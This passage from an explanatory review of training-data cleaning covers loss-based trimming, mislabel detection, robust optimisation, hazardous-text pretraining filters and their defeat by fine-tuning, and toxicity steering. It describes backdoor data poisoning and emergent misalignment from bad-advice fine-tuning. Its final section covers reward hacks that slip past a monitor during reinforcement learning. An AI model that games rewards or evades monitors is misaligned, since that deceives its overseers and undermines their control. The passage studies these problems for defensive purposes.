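$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor qn\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_\theta(z_i),$$

where $\ell_\theta(z_i)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z_i$. Solving this exactly is intractable even for linear regression, so they alternate between the two choices:

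1. Train a network on all the data, stopping early.
2. Compute the loss of every example.
3. Keep the fraction $q$ with the lowest loss.
4. Train a fresh network on those examples and go back to step 2.

The method relies on networks learning patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. Early in training, a car labelled "airplane" has a high loss because it looks like thousands of correctly labelled cars, and the updates from those cars push the network towards "car". Later the network memorises the wrong label and the loss falls. *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a middle phase in which the losses of right and wrong labels form two separate humps, so a cut-off can be placed between them.

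Loss becomes worse at separating wrong labels from right ones as training continues. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a version where human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images. After two passes through the data, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one 98% of the time. After 40 passes, this had fallen to 76%.

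On CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi found that trimming raised accuracy from 62.0% to 81.0% when 40% of labels were systematically wrong, with every mislabeled example in a class given the same wrong label. Training on only the correct examples gave 90.1%. With 10% random errors, trimming raised accuracy from 86.1% to 90.3%.

But Shen and Sanghavi set $q$ five percentage points below the true share of correct labels, so the algorithm always drops correct examples amounting to at least 5% of the dataset. Dropping too many examples can reduce accuracy below what it would be with the errors left in. On a small set of handwritten digits with 10% systematic errors, accuracy was 92.4% without trimming, 92.7% after dropping 15% of the data and 90.6% after dropping 25%.

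### Rare correct examples also have high loss

Suppose a driving dataset contains thousands of photographs of parked cars labelled "go" and a handful labelled "stop" because a child is crouching behind the bumper. Early in training, the network learns that parked cars mean "go", so the correct "stop" labels have a high loss for the same reason as the mislabelled car. Trimming these examples may also keep their loss high. The algorithm re-ranks the whole dataset each round, so a dropped example can return, but the network is unlikely to learn to fit the photographs of crouching children if it never trains on them.

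Trimming can remove nearly all of a small group's influence on a model, as one of Shen and Sanghavi's successful experiments shows. They simulated a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a watermark to a few training images and labels them all as one chosen class. The attack used about 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set. Without trimming, networks put 96–98% of watermarked test images in the attacker's class. After trimming 2% of the data, the share fell to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most about half a percentage point.

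This is an excellent result for a defender. However, the watermarked images are a small, consistent group in which a minor detail changes the label. The photographs of crouching children are also such a group. If the detail had been a real sign of danger, the trimmed network would have missed nearly every dangerous case, and its ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

A larger hypothetical dataset has 1,000,000 examples, of which 30,000 are mislabelled and 1,000 are rare, dangerous and correctly labelled. The pipeline drops the 4% of examples with the highest loss. The fractions of the mislabelled and rare examples that it drops are assumed, not measured.

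| Group | Examples | Dropped | Share dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 30,000 | 27,000 | 90% (assumed) | 3,000 |
| Rare and dangerous | 1,000 | 600 | 60% (assumed) | 400 |
| Ordinary | 969,000 | 12,400 | 1.3% | 956,600 |

This does well by the usual measures, cutting the share of wrong labels from 3% to 0.3% and removing almost no ordinary data, but it also removes 60% of the rare class. A spot check could miss this loss because only 1.5% of the dropped examples are rare ones, so a random sample of 100 dropped examples would contain none of them about 22% of the time.

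Whether trimming is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors on rare cases are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases is rare, and that in use the cleaner labels raise accuracy on ordinary cases by one percentage point while accuracy on rare cases falls from 80% to 40%. Per million cases, the model then makes 9,990 fewer ordinary errors and 400 more dangerous ones. Trimming is better unless a dangerous error is more than about 25 times as harmful as an ordinary one. It is therefore obviously better for labelling holiday photographs, but not for recognizing crouching children.

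### The case for removing suspect labels

The strongest recent evidence for removal comes from Li, Fan and colleagues, who use a signal that still works after the network has memorised a wrong label. For each example, they record which of the network's parameters the gradient would change most, ignoring the gradient's overall size. They compare this pattern with the average for each class, and flag the example if it fits another class better than the one it is labelled with. This works after memorisation because a car labelled "airplane" still activates the parts of the network that respond to cars.

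They then retrained without the flagged examples. Accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average and at most 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. On clean data, the method flagged at most 1.2% of examples, and removing them changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

Removing examples by loss also helped, but less than removing flagged ones. In the 11 settings where both were tested on the same type of network, average accuracy was 77.3% with no removal, 85.8% after removing the examples with the highest final loss and 90.2% after removing the flagged ones. On average, 75.3% of the examples removed by loss were mislabelled, compared with 93.7% of the flagged ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shen and Sanghavi's approach, which measures loss early in training, before the network has memorised the errors, rather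 than at the end.

On the CIFAR datasets and Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, between 90% and 99.7% of the examples the gradient method removed had wrong labels. On Food-101N, food photographs from the web whose labels come from search queries, only 73–77% did. In one set of runs, the method removed 14.2% of 52,867 photographs, including about 2,060 with correct labels.

Accuracy still rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, but that average would look much the same whether those 2,060 photographs were a random selection or every photograph of some unusual way of serving a dish. Li, Fan and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without adding any errors. After only two passes through the data, the method flagged 9–10% of the images, including at least 60% of those the network still got wrong but at most 5% of those it got right. Early false alarms therefore fall mostly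 on correctly labelled examples the network hasn't learned yet, and rare examples are likely to be among them. After 40 passes, the method flagged only about 1% of the images.

### Small classes and systematic errors

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 19 datasets of text and tables, standard automatic detectors removed examples from small classes more often than those classes' share of the data would predict. Models tend to be underconfident about small classes, so correct labels in those classes look suspicious. In a set of text messages that was about 90% legitimate, the five most suspicious messages were all labeled "spam", and three of those labels were correct.

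Calibrating the model first, by adjusting its predicted probabilities until they matched how often it was right, fixed this. Small classes then lost examples at about the same rate as the rest. The text messages ranked most likely to be mislabelled now included two spam messages that the labelling rules had wrongly marked as legitimate. A few dozen held-out examples were enough for calibration to start helping. Adjusting the scores so that every class had the same average did not help.

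This is an easy improvement, but it may not protect a rare group inside a large class. The examples with crouching children share the label "stop" with red lights and ordinary pedestrians. A model can be well calibrated on "stop" as a whole while being badly underconfident on the crouching children, and a small calibration set might not include any of them.

Detectors also fail when errors are common and consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, points out that these methods judge each label by a model trained on the same labels, which works only if most of them are correct. In that dataset, vague category boundaries led to repeated mistakes, which the model learned with high confidence. In a category where most labels are wrong in the same way, the correct labels would have the highest loss, and trimming would remove them first.

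### Training on the worst cases

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does the opposite of trimming by giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. It is meant to help groups on which the model performs badly. One version minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss.

Minimizing the CVaR, the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss, protects groups that nobody has identified. No set of examples can have a higher average loss than the worst set of the same size. So if every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the CVaR is an upper limit on each group's average loss, and lowering it limits the harm to all of them.

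Wrong labels also have high losses. In the dataset of a million examples, setting $\alpha$ to 4% means training only on the 40,000 examples that trimming would drop, each with 25 times its ordinary weight. The rare, dangerous cases rise from 0.1% of the training signal to 1.5%, but wrong labels rise from 3% to 67.5% and outnumber the dangerous cases 45 to 1.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues tested this explanation in *DORO* (2021) on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated. They then removed the 200 records with the highest loss and retrained, doing this for five rounds until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records. DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became much worse again, while ordinary training became only slightly worse.

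The label-flipping test is the more convincing of the two. A high loss doesn't prove that a record is wrong, and the 1,000 removed records probably included accurate records of people who didn't match the prediction.

### DORO: trim first, then upweight

Zhai and colleagues combined trimming with DRO in DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation). In each batch, the algorithm sorts examples by loss, ignores the top fraction $\varepsilon$ and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 1,000, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR version ignores the ten examples with the highest loss and trains on the next 198. An example ignored in one pass can count in the next.

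The researchers compared the methods by their accuracy on whichever predefined group, demographic or otherwise, did worst. The tasks were to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and toxicity in CivilComments, a set of online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | CVaR (%) | CVaR-DORO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
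| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Plain CVaR training did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, while DORO did best on all three. But focusing on the worst cases lowered average accuracy, which on CelebA fell from 95.0% with ordinary training to 82.8% with CVaR.

The results also depend on group labels. The training algorithm didn't use them, but Zhai and colleagues used them on validation data to pick the best version of each model, and found that picking well without them was very hard. Nobody has such labels for an unforeseen kind of disaster.

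### When the trimmed fraction nears the group's size

On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group peaked when 0.5% of examples were trimmed and fell with further trimming. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong, and that trimming more than that removes useful data.

Group size could also explain the result. CelebA's smallest group made up about 0.008 of the data, or about 1,300 photographs. If a group has share $g$ and all its members have high losses, ignoring a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data can exclude up to $\varepsilon/g$ of the group. For CelebA's smallest group, that is up to 62.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and the whole group at $\varepsilon = 0.008$. Both explanations predict a rise and then a fall, so separating them would require an experiment that varies the group's size while holding the error rate fixed.

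Whatever caused the peak on CelebA, a cut as large as a group can remove the whole group, just as the 1% trimmed mean hid up to 100 of the warehouse robot's collisions. In the dataset of a million examples, the dangerous group's share is 0.001 and the error rate is 0.03, so any cut large enough to remove all the errors is at least 30 times the size of the group.

The theory behind DORO is even more restrictive. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the smallest group has share $g$, no group's average loss exceeds the larger of two quantities: three times the loss that DORO minimises, and

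$$\frac{3\sigma}{g}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. But a group with share $g$ can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{g}$, whatever the training method. The theorem improves on this only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $g/9$, which for CelebA's smallest group is 0.0009. The proof also requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least the true error rate. So the guarantee is informative only when errors are much rarer than the rarest group it is supposed to protect.

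Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, also object that DORO's theorems describe only the model that exactly minimises its objective. They point out that nothing shows the algorithm finds or approximates that model, let alone in reasonable time. They call the theorems' assumptions unconventional and note that DORO does not recover the classical guarantees of robust statistics when training and test data come from the same source. Their own method has both an error bound and an efficient algorithm, but it covers only models built on a weighted sum of the inputs, such as logistic regression, not the deep networks Zhai and colleagues used on CelebA.

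### Feldman's long tail

Better algorithms can help only so much, because a single example may not contain enough information to show whether it matters. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. Some are common, but a long tail of others are rare, so many subpopulations will appear exactly once in a dataset.

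Such a singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around $1/n$, which will probably turn up again, so memorising the singleton's label helps with future cases. Or it may come from a subpopulation so rare that it will never matter. An algorithm can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise the useless singletons too if it is to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman proves that the expected error of any algorithm is at least

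$$\text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons it gets wrong}),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. He works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. An algorithm that guessed the singletons' labels among ten classes would get a tenth of them right, so its error would be about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or seven percentage points, above the best possible. This counts every error equally. If some of the singletons are disasters, the cost is higher.

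The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, it is best to memorise it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But when a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, the model can learn the correct label from its many neighbours, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. This suggests trimming where data are dense and keeping examples that have few neighbours, a distinction that a cut-off based on loss alone doesn't make.

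Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and measured how much more often networks classified an image correctly when it was in their training set than when it was not. By this measure, networks memorised about 32% of the images to a substantial degree. These images were a mixture of mislabelled and atypical ones, yet removing them lowered test accuracy more than removing a random 32% did (3.4 points compared with 2.6).

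They also found 1,298 test images for which the model's accuracy depended strongly on a single training image. The two images usually looked alike, such as two photographs of the same unusual object. Deleting the training image would make the model considerably more likely to misclassify the test image, while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text support the theory, but it is unclear whether the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. The survey also notes that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong.

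### Telling atypical examples from mislabelled ones

It may be impossible to tell whether a one-of-a-kind example is mislabelled, but even a few similar examples provide more evidence, and several methods look for that evidence in signals other than the loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) examines how uncertain a network remains about each image. The network stayed uncertain throughout training about mislabelled photographs of skin lesions, but also about difficult ones that were correctly labelled. The method therefore also tracks whether the network's predictions come to agree with the given label over time, which better separates mislabelled images from difficult ones.

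In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the data randomly into two halves and train a network on the first until it fits every example, including the mislabeled ones. They then continue training on the second half alone and record when the network starts to get each example from the first half wrong.

The network quickly forgot mislabelled examples because many correctly labelled examples in the second half of the data contradicted them. It forgot rare examples more slowly because the second half contained few similar examples to overwrite them. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, ranking examples by how quickly they were forgotten rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 94% of the time, compared with 58–90% for measures based on the first round of training. Removing the examples that the network learned last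 made it less accurate, while removing those it forgot first could make it more accurate.

Maini and colleagues also built a dataset with subgroups of 32 to 500 examples. Subgroup size affected how long the network took to learn an example, but had little effect on how long it took to forget one. A pipeline needs this property to remove errors without singling out small groups. In theory, though, the network also forgets rare examples if the second round of training goes on long enough, so the timing of the cut-off matters.

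These tests used wrong labels chosen at random, and the hardest rare cases may behave differently. A photograph of a child behind a parked car looks very much like one of a parked car alone. The second half of the data would contain thousands of parked cars labelled "go", and the network might forget the "stop" label on the child's photograph as fast as it forgets a wrong label. As with the robot's suspected collisions, a person would have to look at the pictures to tell rare cases from mistakes. At ten seconds each, checking all 40,000 examples that the pipeline dropped from the million-example dataset would take about 111 hours.

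## Filtering harmful text out of training data

Trimming by loss is meant to remove errors. Developers of language models also remove text they don't want a model to learn from, even if it is accurate, such as a paper on how a virus spreads through the air. They do most of this before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data, with filters for individual harms left to future models.

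### How a pretraining filter works

A web corpus is too large to check closely, so a filter usually applies a quick test to everything and a more careful one to whatever fails. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such pipeline in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. To remove knowledge related to biological weapons, they used published papers on topics such as dual-use virology as a stand-in for truly dangerous material.

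1. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers. After a second check, 6,178 terms went onto a blocklist.
2. A program searched every document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them.
3. A smaller model, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents in chunks and estimated the probability that each chunk was hazardous.
4. The pipeline deleted a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

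The blocklist cleared 91.6% of about 410 million documents. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so it also flags much ordinary medical text.

The threshold in the last step trades missed harm against lost ordinary text. Suppose a document has probability $p$ of being hazardous, missing a hazardous document costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and losing an ordinary one costs $C_{\text{lost}}$. Deleting the document is the better choice when

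$$p > \frac{C_{\text{lost}}}{C_{\text{lost}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 treats missing harmful text and deleting harmless text as equally bad. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, which makes sense if a miss is about 94 times as bad as a wrong deletion and the probabilities are accurate. They preferred to delete too much, though they didn't derive the threshold by weighing the two mistakes.

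At a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. Deleting every document the blocklist flagged removed 8.42%, or about 34.5 million. If the classifier's labels at 0.5 were correct, nearly nine in ten of the documents flagged by the blocklist were harmless.

### Whose text disappears

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on samples of web pages: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters, which keep text that resembles Wikipedia or web pages popular on Reddit. In each sample, they identified about 128,000 mentions of real people and counted how many each filter removed. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries.

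Under every word list and toxicity classifier, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The Shutterstock lexicon, a list of obscene words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The classifier profanity-check removed far less overall, but it still removed 0.89% of mentions of Western women and 0.21% of mentions of Western men. The other word list, which targets hate speech, removed 0.9% of mentions of post-colonial women, the largest share for any group. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor. Some of the gap therefore reflects what the filters were built to remove, but a word list can't distinguish pornography from testimony about sexual abuse.

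The quality filters removed mentions of men more often, but they were poor safety filters. The Wikipedia version deleted 15% of the sentences yet kept about 90% of the ones the other filters had flagged as harmful.

What gets filtered out also depends on the classifier. The profanity-check tool flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by a classifier built with the FastText library. One filter may therefore remove a rare kind of harmful text that another leaves in, and few developers publish enough detail for outsiders to know which happened. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and concluded that disclosure was getting worse.

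### Removing dangerous knowledge

The strongest argument for deletion is that a model can't output information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, excluding questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

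The unfiltered model got 43.0% right, and the model trained on data filtered by the blocklist alone got 35.4%. Guessing would give 25%. In a harder format that hid the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered model scored 24.4%, which is no better than chance. Their average scores on four general benchmarks were almost the same, at 56.1% and 55.5%.

Many safeguards fail when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller dataset), which is a serious weakness if anyone can download the model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One such method is circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful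 material. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information placed in its prompt, as a search tool would do. Circuit breaking did stop this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning combined with hazardous information in the prompt. The experiments covered only one subject, tested fairly weak models, and used mostly multiple-choice questions.

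### Missing knowledge can be quick to relearn

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the fine-tuning result. They retested the same models after a change that doesn't affect their answers. A language model's attention layers multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. The change multiplies every query by $\alpha$ and divides every key by $\alpha$, which leaves the products the same but alters how fast the model learns. With $\alpha = 8$, ordinary gradient descent moves the key parameters 64 times as far relative to their size, and the query parameters one sixty-fourth as far.

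The table shows averages over three fine-tuning runs on hazardous biology, each with 293 updates.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training data (%) | Accuracy on held-out data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training data. It also made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the parameters were scaled.

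That claim is slightly too strong. On held-out data, rescaling the filtered model cut the gap from about 15 points to 6, and this attack ran for far fewer steps than the original 10,000. Still, rescaling takes a single pass over the parameters, so an attacker could easily do it.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that no measure of missing information can by itself guarantee slow relearning. In their simplest example, the input $x$ is 1 or −1, the correct output is $x$, and the model outputs $ax$. With $a = 0$, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 gives $a = 1$ and a perfect model. The model never saw the task but already had the input feature it needed. Similarly, a language model that has learned ordinary virology may need little further training to learn the dangerous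 parts. Filtering can still slow an attacker down, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, but developers have to show this by testing the model against strong attacks.

### Recognising toxic text

A model that has seen little harmful text may also be worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored each document in the C4 web corpus from 0 to 1 for toxicity, deleted those above a threshold, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text, and separately measured how often it produced such text. The table gives average changes relative to the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

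| Documents deleted | Data kept (%) | Identifying toxicity (%) | Producing toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 97.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Below 0.06 (least toxic) | 92.2 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

Filtering clearly worked for its main purpose, but it made the model worse at recognizing harmful text. The loss was small on average and larger on hard cases. Under the strictest filter, accuracy on an ordinary test of offensive posts fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, while accuracy on one set of adversarial hate-speech examples fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for the text removed from pretraining.

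The strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tasks by 2.7% on average. Having less data may explain part of the drop but can't explain all of it, because deleting the least toxic 8% of documents raised those scores by 1.7%.

### Steering away from toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic data can also make a model easier to correct. They trained models with a billion parameters on the same amount of clean text from C4 and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

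Their main correction method is steering. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then push the activations the other way as the model writes. This does collateral damage if the toxicity direction overlaps with directions for other concepts. For unit vectors $v_i$, Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

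If the directions for toxicity and another concept have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the other concept's direction. In a toy model, adding more examples of a rare feature reduced its overlap with other features. In the language models, simple classifiers that read the activations detected toxicity slightly but significantly better when the models' training data included 4chan posts.

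The next table gives the average toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
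| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the uncorrected model more toxic but every corrected model less toxic. Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65, yet the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic on these prompts than the strongly steered clean model. Steering became less effective again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

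The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, adversarial prompts drew harmful answers from the clean model in 46% of 200 attempts and from the 4chan model in 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. Without steering, attacks on both models succeeded at least 80% of the time. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can turn the steering off and use the more toxic version.

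### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results are compatible because one concerns what a model knows and the other how it tends to behave. Precise facts about a pathogen come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning the facts. Insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests needs no special facts, and a model can learn to do both from text that no filter would flag. This is a hypothesis, but it fits most of the evidence.

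In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on no unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. The rate was 9.6% with one choice of text encoder and 23.1% for models trained on real photographs. Fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate in every condition.

A chatbot without detailed knowledge of pathogens is less useful to an attacker, but it may also fail to recognise the rare request that describes a dangerous experiment in innocent terms. Neither group of researchers tested for this, but the results on adversarial hate speech suggest that developers should do so before using a filtered model as a monitor.

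### Do a few bad examples do most of the harm?

No filter catches everything, so it matters whether the harm comes from a few examples or from many. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues studied this in fine-tuning in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then asked the model 44 questions on other subjects, such as medical emergencies and what it would do as ruler of the world, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

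The researchers estimated how much each example contributed to this. If $\phi$ measures misaligned behaviour and $w_m$ is the weight of example $m$ in training, its influence is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m,$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$ estimates how the trained parameters would move if the example counted slightly more, and $\nabla\phi$ converts that movement into a change in behaviour. The team then removed examples and retrained the model 12 times for each setting to check the estimates.

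Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it from 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the examples that look most harmful are not necessarily the ones that most affect the misalignment rate.

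But a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced roughly the full effect. A small number of bad examples can therefore cause most of the harm, and removing any one small group won't prevent it, because the remaining examples can have the same effect. A filter that catches 95% of bad advice might achieve very little. The model in this experiment trained only on bad advice, though, and in practice good advice in the same dataset might dilute the remaining 5%.

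Influence scores do not transfer well between models either. Scores from other models were less effective for choosing which examples to remove from OLMo's training data, and for career advice some models' rankings were negatively correlated. A developer would have to recompute the scores for each model, which would first require a misaligned version of that model.

### Labels, rewriting and refusals

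Developers can label harmful text instead of deleting it. The model then learns what such text looks like, and users can request harmless text by including the label for it in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested two versions: MEDA attaches a numerical toxicity score to each text, and INST introduces each text with a sentence saying whether it is toxic.

On the ToxiGen prompts, MEDA reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and INST reduced it to 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, MEDA reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and INST to 30.1. Adding unlabelled 4chan posts to the training data and steering the model weakly did better on both, with scores of 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, and interfered less with ordinary text prediction.

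Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes rewriting a harmful document so that it keeps the useful facts but presents the dangerous parts as risky. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns each of the most harmful documents into a dialogue where a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses. These dialogues make up a dataset called RefuseWeb.

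These methods aim to teach better behaviour but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, variants of a filtered model were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could also get the filtered variants to produce harmful answers.

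O'Brien and colleagues also tried training filtered models on false information, using a language model to rewrite the biology papers with errors. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because they still learned enough about the subject from the fake papers to guess well.

Adding good examples looks more promising than filtering for shaping how a model tends to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well improved alignment more than just filtering out discussion of AI misbehaviour. It suggests combining the two, but filtering only especially harmful material.

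### Keeping the text for other models

A developer can also remove harmful text from the main model's training data and use it elsewhere, most obviously to train a separate classifier that recognises harmful requests. Longpre and colleagues recommend keeping toxic text when building a model for this purpose, because the model that scored best on every toxicity-identification test was trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. The *Deep Ignorance* filter's classifier relied on thousands of hazardous papers as training examples.

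Another option is to give the knowledge only to people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models look up hazardous information in a restricted database. This would work because filtered models can still use information in their prompts. A developer could also train the missing material back into a restricted version of the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates that this would cost the developer reasonably little but an attacker quite a lot. All of these uses require the developer to keep a copy of what the filter removed.

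## Dropping, penalising or keeping flagged episodes in reinforcement learning

When a monitor flags some of a model's episodes during reinforcement learning, usually for reward hacking, developers can drop them, penalise them, or keep them and change their instructions.

Whether to drop a flagged episode depends on its reward. If a warehouse robot collides with something, the episode gets a very low reward, and dropping it removes the only signal against collisions. A successful reward hack, the case most of the research covers, gets a high reward that would teach the policy to hack again, so dropping it prevents some harm.

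### What each choice does to the policy update

Suppose a batch has 1,000 episodes and 20% of them are hacks. The monitor flags 90% of the hacks and 5% of the honest episodes, which comes to 180 hacks and 40 honest episodes. Dropping these leaves 780 episodes, of which 20 are hacks, so the share of hacks falls from 20% to 2.6%. However, the remaining hacks are all of the kind the monitor misses, so running it again would find none of them.

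The effect on the policy depends on the rewards. Suppose a hack or a correct solution earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0. Suppose also that half of the honest attempts succeed, and that false alarms are equally common among successes and failures. The table shows each hack's advantage over the batch average.

| Treatment of flagged episodes | Advantage of a caught hack | Advantage of a missed hack | Sum over all 200 hacks |
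|---|---|---|---|
| No action | +0.40 | +0.40 | +80 |
| Dropped | None | +0.49 | +9.7 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.51 | +12 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.38 | +0.62 | −56 |

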